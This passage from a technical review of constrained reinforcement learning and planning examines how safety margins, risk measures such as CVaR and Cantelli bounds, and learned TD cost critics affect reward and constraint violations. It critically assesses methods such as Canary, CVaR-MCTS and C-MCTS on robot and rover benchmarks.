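The same calculation gives a general bound on the reward lost to a margin $m$. Let the slack $\zeta$ be the distance between the limit and the expected cost of the safest available policy. If the best policy is at the limit, switching to the safest one with probability $m/\zeta$ lowers the expected cost by $m$. The lost reward is $m/\zeta$ times the difference in reward between the two policies. For the robot, the slack is 0.09 and the difference is 3, so a margin of 0.045 loses at most 1.5 in reward. If the safest policy is close to the limit, even a small margin can lose a lot of reward.

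Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove a bound of this kind for a margin that covers a different error. Their agent remembers only its most recent observations and actions, so its model misjudges costs by up to some amount $m$. Lowering the limit by $m$ ensures that every policy that is acceptable in the model is acceptable in reality. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the best reward in the model then falls below the true optimum by at most

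$$m + \frac{2m}{(1-\gamma)(\zeta - 2m)} .$$

The bound applies only when the slack is more than twice the margin. It tends to zero as the agent's memory lengthens, because $m$ shrinks.

### The sample cost of never exceeding the limit

Tolerating small violations is an alternative to a margin. Theoretical work on CMDPs distinguishes relaxed feasibility, where the policy may exceed the limit by a small $\varepsilon$, from strict feasibility, where the policy may not exceed the limit at all. In both cases the reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

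Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compared the two for a planner with a simulator. Their algorithm samples next states the same number of times for every state and action, builds a model from the results, and solves the model with a Lagrange multiplier. For strict feasibility it also tightens the limit. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples is

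$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2} .$$

The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem without a cost limit. For the strict case, Vaswani and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems.

The mixing argument explains the difference. Since total reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, lowering the limit by $m$ can reduce reward by up to $m/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. Keeping this loss below $\varepsilon$ requires a margin no larger than $\varepsilon\zeta(1-\gamma)$, and the errors in the cost estimate can be no larger than the margin. Under relaxed feasibility, they only have to be smaller than $\varepsilon$. Because the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, strict feasibility requires $1/(\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2)$ times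 as many samples, which is the ratio of the two expressions above.

If the slack is a fraction $f$ of the largest possible total cost, this factor is $1/f^2$, so a slack of a tenth requires about 100 times as many samples. For the robot, where a journey costs at most 1, the factor is about 120 at a limit of 0.10. At a limit of 0.05, the slack is 0.04 and the factor is 625. These are worst-case rates, and an actual problem may be much easier.

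Choosing the margin also requires knowing the slack. Vaswani and colleagues show that the planner can estimate the slack to within a factor of two, using a number of extra samples proportional to $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$.

The same gap appears when the agent has no simulator and learns from real episodes. Liu and colleagues proved that, for episodes of $H$ steps, the relaxed version needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and the strict version about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers limits on the long-run average per step. Its margin is $\varepsilon\zeta/32$, again proportional to the slack, and the number of samples again grows with $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$.

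### Limits on the probability of a large total cost

Some operators want more than a limit on the average cost. They may require that the total cost of an episode exceed $\ell$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now a probability such as 2%. This requirement needs a different margin, which depends on how much the total cost varies from episode to episode.

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest threshold that the total cost exceeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The operator requires this threshold to be no higher than $\ell$. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes. On the robot's short route with $\varepsilon = 10\%$, the VaR is 0 because the probability of a collision is only 8%. The CVaR is 0.8 because, in every hundred journeys, eight of the worst ten end in a collision. Keeping CVaR below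 $\ell$ is therefore stricter than keeping VaR below it.

Cantelli's inequality bounds the same probability from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total cost alone. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb{P}(C - \mu \ge \lambda) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2} .$$

Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with a finite variance, and no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter. For the short route, it gives an upper bound of 8% on the probability of a cost of at least 1, which equals the true probability. For a cost of at least 0.5, the bound is 29%, although the true probability is still 8%.

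Tangri and Calliess built a reinforcement learning method, Canary, on this inequality. Setting $\lambda = \ell - \mu$ and requiring the bound to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon - 1\Big)\sigma^2 \le (\ell-\mu)^2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac1\varepsilon - 1} \le \ell .$$

At $\varepsilon = 2\%$ the square root is 7, so the mean must be seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs were normally distributed, about two would be enough. More rollouts don't reduce this margin, because $\sigma$ is the spread between episodes, not the standard error. Every policy that meets the Cantelli constraint also meets the CVaR constraint, and every one that meets the CVaR constraint meets the VaR constraint.

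To train with this constraint, Canary needs a form of the variance that it can compute step by step. It tracks $y_t$, the cost accumulated before step $t$. Without discounting, the square of the total cost is the sum of $c_t^2 + 2y_tc_t$ over all steps. For costs of 1 and then 2, the terms are 1 and 8, which add up to $3^2$. Canary then improves the policy in small steps, like an earlier method called constrained policy optimization (CPO). Tangri and Calliess prove a limit on how far one update can overshoot the constraint, but the proof doesn't account for errors in estimating the mean and variance from rollouts.

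They argue that the constraint's main advantage is statistical. The obvious alternative, an indicator that equals 1 when an episode's cost exceeds $\ell$ and 0 otherwise, gives noisier estimates as violations become rarer. A CVaR estimate uses only the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of $N$ episodes, so its relative variance is of order $1/(\varepsilon N)$. With 1,000 episodes, $\varepsilon = 2\%$ and some cost in every episode, CVaR uses about 20 episodes, while the Cantelli estimate uses all 1,000. Unlike the other two, the Cantelli estimate doesn't deteriorate as the threshold becomes stricter.

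The result requires several assumptions, including that the constraint value stays in proportion to the sampled part of the estimate. This assumption excludes policies right at the boundary. The result also applies only to unbiased estimators. Canary uses slightly biased ones, for which Tangri and Calliess prove similar rates under a further assumption. In a test on a simulated frozen lake, the relative variances behaved as predicted over 30 training runs.

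They then compared Canary with four other methods on three tasks at $\varepsilon = 2\%$. In EcoAnt, the walking robot mentioned earlier has to move fast on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot has to reach a target while avoiding hazards. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid and incurs a cost of 1 for every visit to an icy tile. PPO ignores cost, CPO uses the indicator, and CPPO and CVaR-CPO limit CVaR. Each table cell gives the violation probability, the share of 30 runs that stayed within 2%, and the reward, all measured over the second half of training.

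| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% / 0% / 123 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |
| CPPO | 4.8% / 3% / 48 | 4.5% / 47% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 0% / 1.0 |
| CPO | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 |
| PPO | 69.4% / 0% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 0% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 0% / 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability on every task, but its caution reduced its reward. On IcyLake it earned 28% less than CVaR-CPO, but many more of its runs were safe. PointGoal is the fairest comparison because the two methods had the same share of safe runs. Canary's mean reward there was 38% lower, although the standard errors of 0.6 and 2.0 leave the size of the difference uncertain. On EcoAnt, Canary violated the limit a tenth as often as the operator would have accepted, but no other method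 was reliably safe, so the reward it lost by being this cautious is harder to judge.

Tangri and Calliess also looked for the source of this caution. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run ended slightly outside the Cantelli constraint, so the unused allowance came from the inequality, not the training algorithm. On IcyLake, 22 of 30 runs ended inside the constraint, which means the algorithm made the policies more cautious than the constraint required. Better cost estimates would not remove the caution due to the inequality.

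Assuming normally distributed costs would reduce the margin, but it would be dangerous because it greatly underestimates the violation rate. On EcoAnt, the mean was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit. A normal distribution would put the violation rate at about one in a billion, but the actual rate was two million times higher. On PointGoal, the actual rate was 30,000 times higher than a normal distribution would predict.

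### Margins inside a tree search

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, bring CVaR limits into tree search. Their first planner, CVaR-MCTS, has a Lagrange multiplier like CC-POMCP but applies it to the estimated CVaR of the total cost. It also adds a margin to the cost of each action $a$ at each state $s$,

$$\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1+N(s,a)}} ,$$

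so actions that the search has rarely tried look more expensive. With 100 visits to a state and 20 tries of an action, the margin is 0.66 on a scale where costs run from 0 to 1.

The second planner, W-MCTS, adds a further margin of $L\varepsilon_0/\sqrt{N(s)}$ to cover all cost distributions within a certain distance of the sampled one. That distance shrinks as the search visits the state more often. The factor $L$ is 10 when CVaR averages the worst tenth of outcomes, because an error in the overall distribution can have ten times the effect on that average.

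For CVaR-MCTS, Zhang and colleagues state a guarantee for the case where the estimated CVaR is within the limit. With probability $1-\delta$, the true CVaR then exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$, provided that every node inside the tree has at least

$$N = \frac{4\,\ln(2/\delta)}{q^2\epsilon^2}$$

visits, where $q$ is the fraction of worst outcomes and there is one cost limit. For the worst tenth, 95% confidence and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 148,000 visits per node. The nodes a few levels down in an ordinary search receive a few dozen. The guarantee is also of the relaxed kind, since it permits a small violation.

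The proof also has weaknesses. It applies Hoeffding's inequality at one fixed threshold but then uses the result for all thresholds at once. A stronger standard inequality can fix this. More seriously, the proof sets the number of rollouts equal to the number of steps in a rollout and treats the samples in a search tree as independent.

On a grid, both planners steered around hazards that ordinary MCTS often crossed. Zhang and colleagues then ran seven methods on four simulated traffic tasks, 30 times each. On the highway task, W-MCTS earned a reward of 0.836 at a cost of 0.148, CVaR-MCTS earned 0.763 at a cost of 0.221, and ordinary MCTS earned 0.414 at a cost of 0.573. The extra margin appears to have increased reward.

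However, reward and cost add up to between 0.98 and 1.00 for every method on every task. A method that lowered its cost therefore gained about as much reward, so the tests can't measure how much reward a safety margin gives up. The cost limit was 4 over 20 steps, but the reported costs lie between 0 and 1, so it is also hard to tell which methods met it. If the reported costs are averages per step, the limit is 0.2, and even W-MCTS exceeded it with a CVaR of 0.236 on the highway. If they are totals, all seven methods met it easily. One baseline is called C-MCTS, but its description mixes the planner of Parthasarathy and colleagues with that of Lee and colleagues, so the results are weak evidence about either.

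### Whether margins compound

The main objection to margins in sequential planning is that they accumulate. Suppose the robot's journey consists of ten corridors, each with an expected cost of 0.008, and the planner estimates each one from 100 separate rollouts. A 95% margin for one corridor is about 0.015. Ten such margins add up to 0.147, so the planner treats a journey with an expected cost of 0.08 as if it cost 0.227. But the errors of independent estimates partly cancel, so a single 95% margin for the total is 0.046. With $T$ equal steps, the sum of the separate margins is $\sqrt T$ times too large.

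Tail measures compound in a similar way. Taking the average of the worst tenth at each of three successive steps can mean planning for outcomes as rare as one in a thousand. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* avoids this with the entropic risk measure,

$$\frac1\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big],$$

in which a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to bad outcomes. For independent costs, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations, so the values for the individual steps add up exactly to the value for the total. According to the paper, no other risk measure allows this step-by-step calculation. It is costly to estimate, because the proven error bound grows with $e^{2\beta R}$, where $R$ bounds the size of the costs. Raising $\beta R$ from 1 to 3 multiplies the bound by 55.

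For limits on expected cost, the simplest reply is to apply the margin once, to the total. The strict feasibility results do this by lowering the limit. Liu and colleagues even set the cost of each step below its estimate, which encourages the agent to explore, and compensate by lowering the limit once.

When a planner needs error terms for individual steps, it can base them on variance. Liu and colleagues explain that some earlier analyses were loose because they multiplied the model error at every step by the largest possible future total, $H$, so the terms added up to something proportional to $H^2$ over $H$ steps. By Sobel's formula, the variances contributed by the steps add up to the variance of the total, which can't exceed $H^2$. Terms based on those variances add up to at most $H^{3/2}$, which is a tenth of $H^2$ for an episode of 100 steps.

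Checking many nodes at once is less of a problem than adding up their margins. To keep the chance of any error among 1,000 comparisons at or below 5%, whether or not they are independent, the planner can allow each one an error probability $\delta$ of 0.005%. Each margin is then only 1.8 times as large as it would be with $\delta$ at 5%, because Hoeffding's margin depends on $\delta$ only through its logarithm.

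Nodes deep in the tree get few visits, and this problem is harder to avoid. A node with 20 visits has a Hoeffding margin of 0.27, so a planner with a limit of 0.10 that checked every node separately would forbid nearly everything a few levels down. Checking only the total at the root avoids this, provided the rollouts used for the root estimate follow the plan the agent will carry out.

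## The view that a learned cost estimate removes the noise

A safety margin keeps the planner back from the cost limit to allow for noise in the cost estimate, but does not reduce that noise. Parthasarathy and colleagues attribute the caution of earlier planners to high-variance rollout averages. Their planner, C-MCTS, replaces these averages with a cost critic trained before deployment by temporal-difference (TD) learning. The critic's estimates should vary less, so the planner should be able to work closer to the limit and earn more reward without exceeding it.

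We can use statistical theory to determine when TD learning makes a cost estimate more accurate. But we need experiments to find out whether the extra accuracy increases reward, especially since CC-POMCP adds no safety margin that a more accurate estimate could shrink.

### How TD learning estimates a cost

TD learning updates a prediction before the episode has ended. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, proved that it converges in special cases, although earlier programs such as Samuel's checkers player already used it. C-MCTS uses a version called SARSA(0), which keeps a prediction $Q_C(s,a)$ of the total future cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Once the agent knows the cost $C$ of the step, the next state $s'$ and its next action $a'$, it sets

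$$Q_C(s,a) \leftarrow Q_C(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,C + \gamma\, Q_C(s',a') - Q_C(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size.

Suppose the robot predicts a cost of 0.10 for entering a corridor. It gets through without a collision and predicts 0.06 for the rest of the journey. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no discounting, its prediction for the corridor falls to 0.096. A Monte Carlo update would happen only at the end of the journey and would move the prediction towards the actual total, which is 0 or 1.

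*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the usual explanation of the difference. A Monte Carlo total adds up the chance events of a whole trajectory, while the TD target contains only one random reward and one random transition. But the TD target is biased, because the prediction at the next state is still wrong while the agent is learning.

Sobel's formula quantifies this. If the prediction at the next state is held fixed, a TD target contains only the variance due to the first step. On a journey through ten corridors, each with a 0.8% chance of a collision that costs 1 and doesn't end the journey, the total cost has a variance of 0.079. The one-step target has a variance of 0.008, a tenth as much.

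However, a target with less variance doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Suppose the planner records 100 journeys, all through the same ten corridors, and fits TD predictions until they are consistent with the data. The prediction for the whole journey is then the sum of the ten average corridor costs, which equals the average of the 100 totals. TD learning and Monte Carlo therefore give the same estimate, with the same error. The noise that TD learning removed from the target is still in the predictions for later corridors.

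### Sharing data between rollouts

TD learning gains accuracy when rollouts from different starting points reach the same state. Suppose 10 rollouts start at A and 990 start at B, and all of them pass through the same junction without incurring any cost on the way. After the junction, each has an 8% chance of a collision. A direct average for A uses only the 10 rollouts that started there and has a standard error of 0.086. A TD estimate for A uses the prediction at the junction, which is based on all 1,000 rollouts, so its standard error is 0.0086.

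Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out how large this gain is in general. They studied a fixed policy with finitely many states, a table of predictions, and a batch of independent trajectories. For a state $s$ and a later state $s'$, let $N(s')$ be the number of visits to $s'$ in a trajectory and $N(s \to s')$ the number that come after a visit to $s$. As the batch grows, the squared error of TD learning divided by that of Monte Carlo approaches

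$$\phi(s) = \sum_{s'} \mu_s(s')\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[N(s \to s')]}{\mathbb{E}[N(s')]} .$$

The fraction is the share of visits to $s'$ that come from trajectories through $s$. The weights $\mu_s(s')$ add up to 1. Each is proportional to the product of how often a trajectory from $s$ visits $s'$ and the variance that a single step from $s'$ contributes.

In the junction example, all the variance arises at the junction, and 1% of the visits there come from A. The squared error therefore falls to 1% of its Monte Carlo value, and the standard error to a tenth. The gain shrinks quickly if some of the risk arises before the junction. If the corridor from A to the junction has its own 2% chance of a collision with cost 1, it contributes 21% of the variance, and only A's 10 rollouts provide data about it. The ratio $\phi$ rises from 0.01 to 0.22, and the learned estimate reduces the standard error only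 from 0.097 to 0.045.

Cheikhi and Russo checked the theory on simulated processes. In one, each trajectory moved at random through layers of five states. With a horizon of 120 and 2,000 trajectories, TD learning had about a fifth of the squared error of Monte Carlo. In another, trajectories of 20 steps stayed separate until a chosen step and then met. TD's advantage shrank as the meeting point moved later, and the two methods gave identical estimates when the trajectories met only at the end.

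The gain was much larger for the difference between the predictions for two starting states, where the squared error fell by a factor of up to 100. Both predictions use the same estimate at the state where their paths meet, so an error there cancels. That helps a planner rank two routes by cost, but not compare either one with a limit. If the estimate at the junction is 0.11 instead of 0.08, the estimates for A and B are both 0.03 too high. Their difference is still correct, but both appear to exceed the robot's limit of 0.10. A shared estimate is less likely to be far off, but a large error in it affects every route that depends on it.

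The gain also depends on what counts as the same state. If the robot's record of the junction includes where it came from, there are two junction states, and they share no data. Cheikhi and Russo point out that TD learning loses its benefit when the state description includes too much of the past. CC-POMCP's search tree is an extreme case, because its nodes are complete histories. Two sequences of moves that bring a rover to the same square in the same condition stay in separate branches. Every simulation that reaches a node has passed through all the nodes above it, so $\phi$ is 1, and TD updates inside the tree would have no benefit. A critic that receives only the current state can combine the data from all these branches.

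Leaving out the past is safe only if the past doesn't affect future costs. If robots from A arrive at the junction with a low battery and have a 12% chance of a collision from there, the shared estimate is still about 0.08. That estimate is precise, but it is too low for robots from A and falls below the limit when their true risk is above it.

### The length of the update

A TD update can add up the actual costs of the first $k$ steps and use a prediction for the rest. A large $k$ brings it close to Monte Carlo. *Bias-Variance Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates* (Kearns and Singh, 2000) gave the first rigorous bounds on how the choice of $k$ affects the error.

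To keep the analysis simple, they let learning proceed in phases. In each phase the learner receives $n$ fresh trajectories from every state and updates all its predictions at once. They wrote the result for rewards between −1 and 1 per step, and it applies equally to costs. If $\Delta_t$ is the largest prediction error at any state after phase $t$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\Delta_t \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\ln(k/\delta)}{n}} + \gamma^k\,\Delta_{t-1} .$$

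The first term covers the randomness of the $k$ observed steps and grows with $k$. The second is the error inherited from the previous predictions, and it shrinks as $k$ grows.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $n = 3{,}000$, $\delta = 0.1$ and an initial error of 1, 25-step updates lower the bound to 0.76 after one phase, but it never falls below 0.74. With one-step updates, the bound takes six phases to reach 0.76 but eventually approaches 0.48. Kearns and Singh also found, in a simulated ring of five states averaged over 5,000 runs, that long updates learned faster and short ones ended with a smaller error. Starting with long updates and gradually shortening them did better than any fixed length.

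For a cost critic, this favours the one-step updates of SARSA(0) if training can continue for many rounds. A critic trained before deployment has more time for this than an online planner, which must act within seconds and may have to stop while its predictions are still biased.

But the bound doesn't prove that TD learning has less variance than Monte Carlo. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, note that it ignores two sources of noise: the randomness in which states the rollouts reach after $k$ steps, and the sampling errors already in earlier predictions. If the learner started with perfectly correct predictions, TD updates would add noise to them. The bound also grows without limit as $k$ increases, while the error of a Monte Carlo average stays bounded.

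They supplied the missing proof for the same phased setting. After many phases, the variance of a TD prediction is at most that of a Monte Carlo average over $n$ rollouts, for any $k$. TD learning has used many phases of data by then, so they also compared the two methods on equal amounts of data. For the same number of simulated steps and the same starting predictions, several short updates have at most the variance of a single long one.

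According to Pan and Schölkopf, the variance falls because a prediction indirectly averages over more independent trajectories than the $n$ that start at its own state. The two methods can tie when all $n$ rollouts lead to the same next state. In the junction example, rollouts that meet produce the gain because they give the junction 100 times as much data as A. In the phased setting, every state receives the same $n$ fresh rollouts, so the junction is no better sampled than A. In both cases, the variance depends on the number of independent rollouts behind the prediction.

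### How C-MCTS trains its critic

C-MCTS moves cost estimation to a training phase before deployment. This phase uses a simulator that can be slower and more accurate than the one the planner uses when it has to act quickly.

Training starts with some value of the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. A tree search planner that maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost plays several episodes in the accurate simulator. The training loop then adjusts $\lambda$ as CC-POMCP does, but it uses the average cost of these whole episodes and finishes before deployment. The step size starts at $\alpha_0$ and shrinks, and the loop stops once it meets a tolerance $\epsilon$.

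The loop keeps the data from every value of $\lambda$ it tried. The planner takes too many risks at low values and too few at high values, so the data cover both sides of the cost limit. A critic trained only on safe behaviour would have little basis for identifying dangerous actions. C-MCTS then trains an ensemble of neural networks on these data with SARSA(0). The networks all predict the same future cost, and C-MCTS uses the differences between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

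The argument that training converges combines two known results. Lee and colleagues showed that the best $\lambda$ minimises a convex function, so suitably shrinking steps lead to it if the planner finds a near-optimal policy for each $\lambda$ and the cost averages are accurate enough. SARSA(0) with a table of predictions converges to the expected cost of a fixed policy if it keeps visiting every state and action. Neither result fully covers the finished critic, because its data come from several policies, its predictions come from neural networks instead of a table, and the agent's policy after deployment differs from all those that produced the data.

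### How the planner uses the critic

At deployment, C-MCTS no longer needs a multiplier. It searches for the highest reward and uses the critic to cut branches from the tree. For an action $a$ in a state $s_t$ that lies $t$ steps down a simulated path, it prunes the branch if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i C_i + \gamma^t\,\bar Q_C(s_t,a) > \hat c \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma_Q(s_t,a) \le \sigma_{\max} .$$

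The sum is the cost already incurred on the path, $\bar Q_C$ is the ensemble's average prediction of the cost still to come, and $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of the individual predictions.

The second condition means that the planner prunes an action only when the networks agree that it is too costly. Suppose the limit is 0.10, $\sigma_{\max}$ is 0.1, and the ensemble has three networks. If they predict 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 for an action, the planner prunes it. If they predict 0.05, 0.30 and 0.55, the average is three times the limit, but the planner keeps the action because the standard deviation, which is above 0.2, exceeds $\sigma_{\max}$. A safety margin based on the same ensemble would do the opposite, since it would add a multiple of $\sigma_Q$ to the average and reject the second action by a wider margin than the first.

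The networks tend to disagree about situations that were rare in training, where their average prediction is unreliable. This choice avoids pruning on such predictions, which could remove good actions needlessly. But it also leaves the planner with no protection against cost in those situations, because the search itself maximises only reward.

Even with a perfect critic, the pruning rule can also be more cautious than the CMDP requires, because it applies a limit on average cost to each simulated path. After a simulated collision with a cost of 1, no continuation passes a limit of 0.10, even though the expected cost of the robot's short route is only 0.08. Pruning also cannot randomise between actions. At a limit of 0.05, the planner would prune the short route and always take the long one, earning 7 instead of the 8.71 it could earn by choosing randomly between the routes with the right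 probabilities.

A planner can learn its cost estimates without TD learning. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) does this for problems with a limit on the probability of failure. It trains a neural network on whole episodes, labelling each step 1 if a failure follows before the episode ends and 0 otherwise. These labels have the full variance of Monte Carlo outcomes, but the network reduces the noise by fitting many episodes at once. During the search, the network's prediction replaces a rollout. If an action has an immediate failure probability $p$ and the network predicts a later failure with probability $p'$, the planner combines them as $p + \delta(1-p)p'$, where $\delta$ discounts the future.

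ConstrainedZero also handles the case where no action looks acceptable, which led to random moves under the simple ban that Lee and colleagues tested. Each node has its own threshold, which starts at the target failure probability $\Delta_0$. The threshold rises by $\eta(1-\Delta_0)$ when the estimated failure probability of the action just explored exceeds it and falls by $\eta\Delta_0$ otherwise, but the planner never applies a threshold below $\Delta_0$. With a target of 1%, one action above the threshold raises it by as much as 99 actions below would lower it. CC-POMCP estimates cost with rollouts during the search and C-MCTS does not, although Moss and colleagues list C-MCTS among the planners that do.

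C-MCTS differs from CC-POMCP in two ways that matter for the claim about variance. It uses TD targets, and it draws on a large stock of data collected in advance, while CC-POMCP estimates costs from scratch in every search. The larger stock of data would reduce noise even with Monte Carlo targets.

### Rewards and costs on Rocksample

Parthasarathy and colleagues tested C-MCTS mainly on Rocksample, the rover problem from the 2018 experiments. In their version, the rover earns 10 for each good rock it collects and 10 for leaving the grid on the right. It loses 10 for each bad rock it collects, and 100 for leaving on another side or trying to collect a rock where there is none. Only using the sensor incurs a cost, again 1 per use, and the cost limit is still 1. The discount factor is 0.95.

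The sensor identifies a rock correctly with probability $(2^{-d/d_0}+1)/2$, where $d$ is the distance to the rock and $d_0$ is a constant. It is always right at distance zero and right three times out of four at distance $d_0$. The rover must choose its measurements carefully because a single measurement at the first step uses the whole cost allowance, while two fit within it if the rover waits about 14 steps. Cost depends only on when the rover uses its sensor, so it varies between rollouts only because the actions differ.

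The experiments compared three planners over 100 episodes: C-MCTS, CC-POMCP, and ordinary MCTS that is given the best value of $\lambda$ in advance and subtracts the penalty from its reward. C-MCTS stayed close to the cost limit but consistently below it. CC-POMCP stayed further below the limit and earned less reward. The table shows discounted rewards when CC-POMCP had about a thousand times as many planning iterations per decision as C-MCTS.

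| Task | C-MCTS, $2^{10}$ iterations | CC-POMCP, $2^{20}$ iterations | Advantage of C-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocksample(5,7) | 13.93 | 13.72 | 2% |
| Rocksample(7,8) | 11.0 | 9.83 | 12% |
| Rocksample(11,11) | 7.14 | 5.26 | 36% |

On Rocksample(15,15), C-MCTS earned 14.29 with only $2^8$ iterations, and CC-POMCP never reached that level.

The smallest of these differences, 0.21 on Rocksample(5,7), is probably not meaningful. If the reward of a single episode has a standard deviation of 5, which is modest when each rock is worth 10, the difference between two averages of 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.7, well above 0.21. The difference of 1.88 on Rocksample(11,11) is more than two and a half times this standard error.

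The iteration counts also leave out the training phase, which C-MCTS needs and CC-POMCP does not. C-MCTS runs a full tree search at every step of every training episode, at several values of $\lambda$, before its first real decision. An operator who sends the same rover on thousands of similar missions spreads this computation over all of them, but for a single mission, training may take more computation than it saves.

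Still, a lack of computing time for CC-POMCP does not easily explain the results. If its estimates were averages of independent rollouts, a thousand times as many rollouts would make their standard error about 32 times smaller.

Ordinary MCTS with the best $\lambda$ also earned more than CC-POMCP and came close to the cost limit, although it too relies on averaged rollouts. But it exceeded the limit in many episodes. C-MCTS had the fewest such violations of the three planners, and on Rocksample(11,11) it also earned more than ordinary MCTS.

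Parthasarathy and colleagues attribute the low number of violations to the lower variance of TD estimates. The pruning rule is a more direct explanation. It adds the cost already incurred to the predicted cost, so it discourages further measurements on any path that has reached the cost limit. This limits the cost of individual episodes, and violations are counted per episode. Ordinary MCTS with a fixed $\lambda$ applies the same penalty to a measurement regardless of how much cost the rover has already incurred.

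Pruning could also increase reward by leaving fewer branches to explore, so the search can use its simulations to look further ahead. For the same number of iterations, C-MCTS built the deepest trees on average. CC-POMCP's trees were also deep on Rocksample(11,11), where the gap in reward is largest, yet its reward was poor. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that its multiplier probably got stuck at a bad value there, which would be a problem with the search, not with the variance of its cost estimates.

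### A planner with the wrong model

Their other test, Safe Gridworld, gives the planner an inaccurate simulator. An agent on an 8-by-8 grid has to travel from the bottom left to the top right without entering unsafe squares. Each unsafe square costs 1, and the cost limit is 0. Eight squares at the top are windy, and in reality the wind pushes the agent down one square with probability 0.3. Both planners search with a simulator that has no wind. The simulator that trains the critic has wind, but with probability 0.25.

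C-MCTS ran 512 iterations per decision and CC-POMCP ran about a million. CC-POMCP sometimes went along the top and sometimes up the right-hand side. Both routes would be fine without wind, but it broke the limit in 11 of 100 episodes. C-MCTS always kept to the two right-hand columns and had no violations in 100 episodes, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 3%.

The test shows the value of learning costs from a more accurate simulator, which is useful when that simulator is too slow for planning. It provides little evidence about variance. CC-POMCP's error is a bias, because more rollouts in a simulator without wind cannot reveal the danger of wind. Parthasarathy and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they designed the test around the difference between the models. CC-POMCP was also not cautious enough here, whereas it was too cautious on Rocksample.

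### What C-MCTS is sensitive to

Parthasarathy and colleagues also varied three parts of the method on Rocksample(7,8), averaging over 100 runs each time. They chose the step size $\alpha_0$ and the tolerance $\epsilon$ separately for each comparison, so results are comparable only within each one.

The first part was the number of planning iterations during training. With more iterations, the critic learned from a better policy, and the deployed planner operated closer to the limit. With fewer iterations, the deployed planner exceeded the limit. A critic predicts the cost of the behaviour it was trained on, and a weak training planner uses its measurements differently from the deployed planner, which causes an error in the predictions that low variance doesn't correct.

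With the ensemble threshold $\sigma_{\max}$ at 0.1, the average cost exceeded the limit, while at 0.5 it stayed below the limit, with far fewer violations. The lower threshold was less safe because it makes the planner ignore most of the critic's cost predictions, since the networks' outputs are seldom that close together. The higher threshold accepts predictions that vary by up to half the cost limit of 1. In this problem, the ensemble's average was worth acting on even when the individual predictions differed considerably.

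Finally, Parthasarathy and colleagues trained the critic in simulators that exaggerated the sensor's range by adding 10 or 40 to $d_0$, which produced errors of up to 11.7% and 32.5%, respectively, in the sensor's predicted accuracy. The planner was safer with the smaller error. With the larger one, its cost was further from the limit, and they attribute the violations to the critic relying too heavily on the sensor. A rover with a better sensor needs fewer measurements to judge a rock, so a critic trained with an exaggerated sensor can underestimate how many measurements the real rover will make.

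## The view that the search procedure causes the caution

Kurečka and colleagues agree that CC-POMCP loses reward by staying too far below its cost limit, but they blame the way it uses its cost estimates. If they are right, a planner with exact estimates could still be over-cautious. They argue that the Lagrange multiplier converges slowly, and that the rule for passing on the remaining allowance after each move doesn't depend on how the move turned out. Tree search can also overestimate cost systematically, because it averages in the costs of exploratory actions or because its rollouts choose worse actions than the agent will. Averaging over more searches would not remove these biases.

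### Finding the right multiplier

CC-POMCP draws a new random $\lambda$ before every real move and has one search to correct it. Until $\lambda$ is close to its best value, the search collects data under a policy that is too cautious or too risky. When $\lambda$ is too high, most simulations go to safe branches with little reward, and the search collects little data about better branches that still satisfy the cost constraint.

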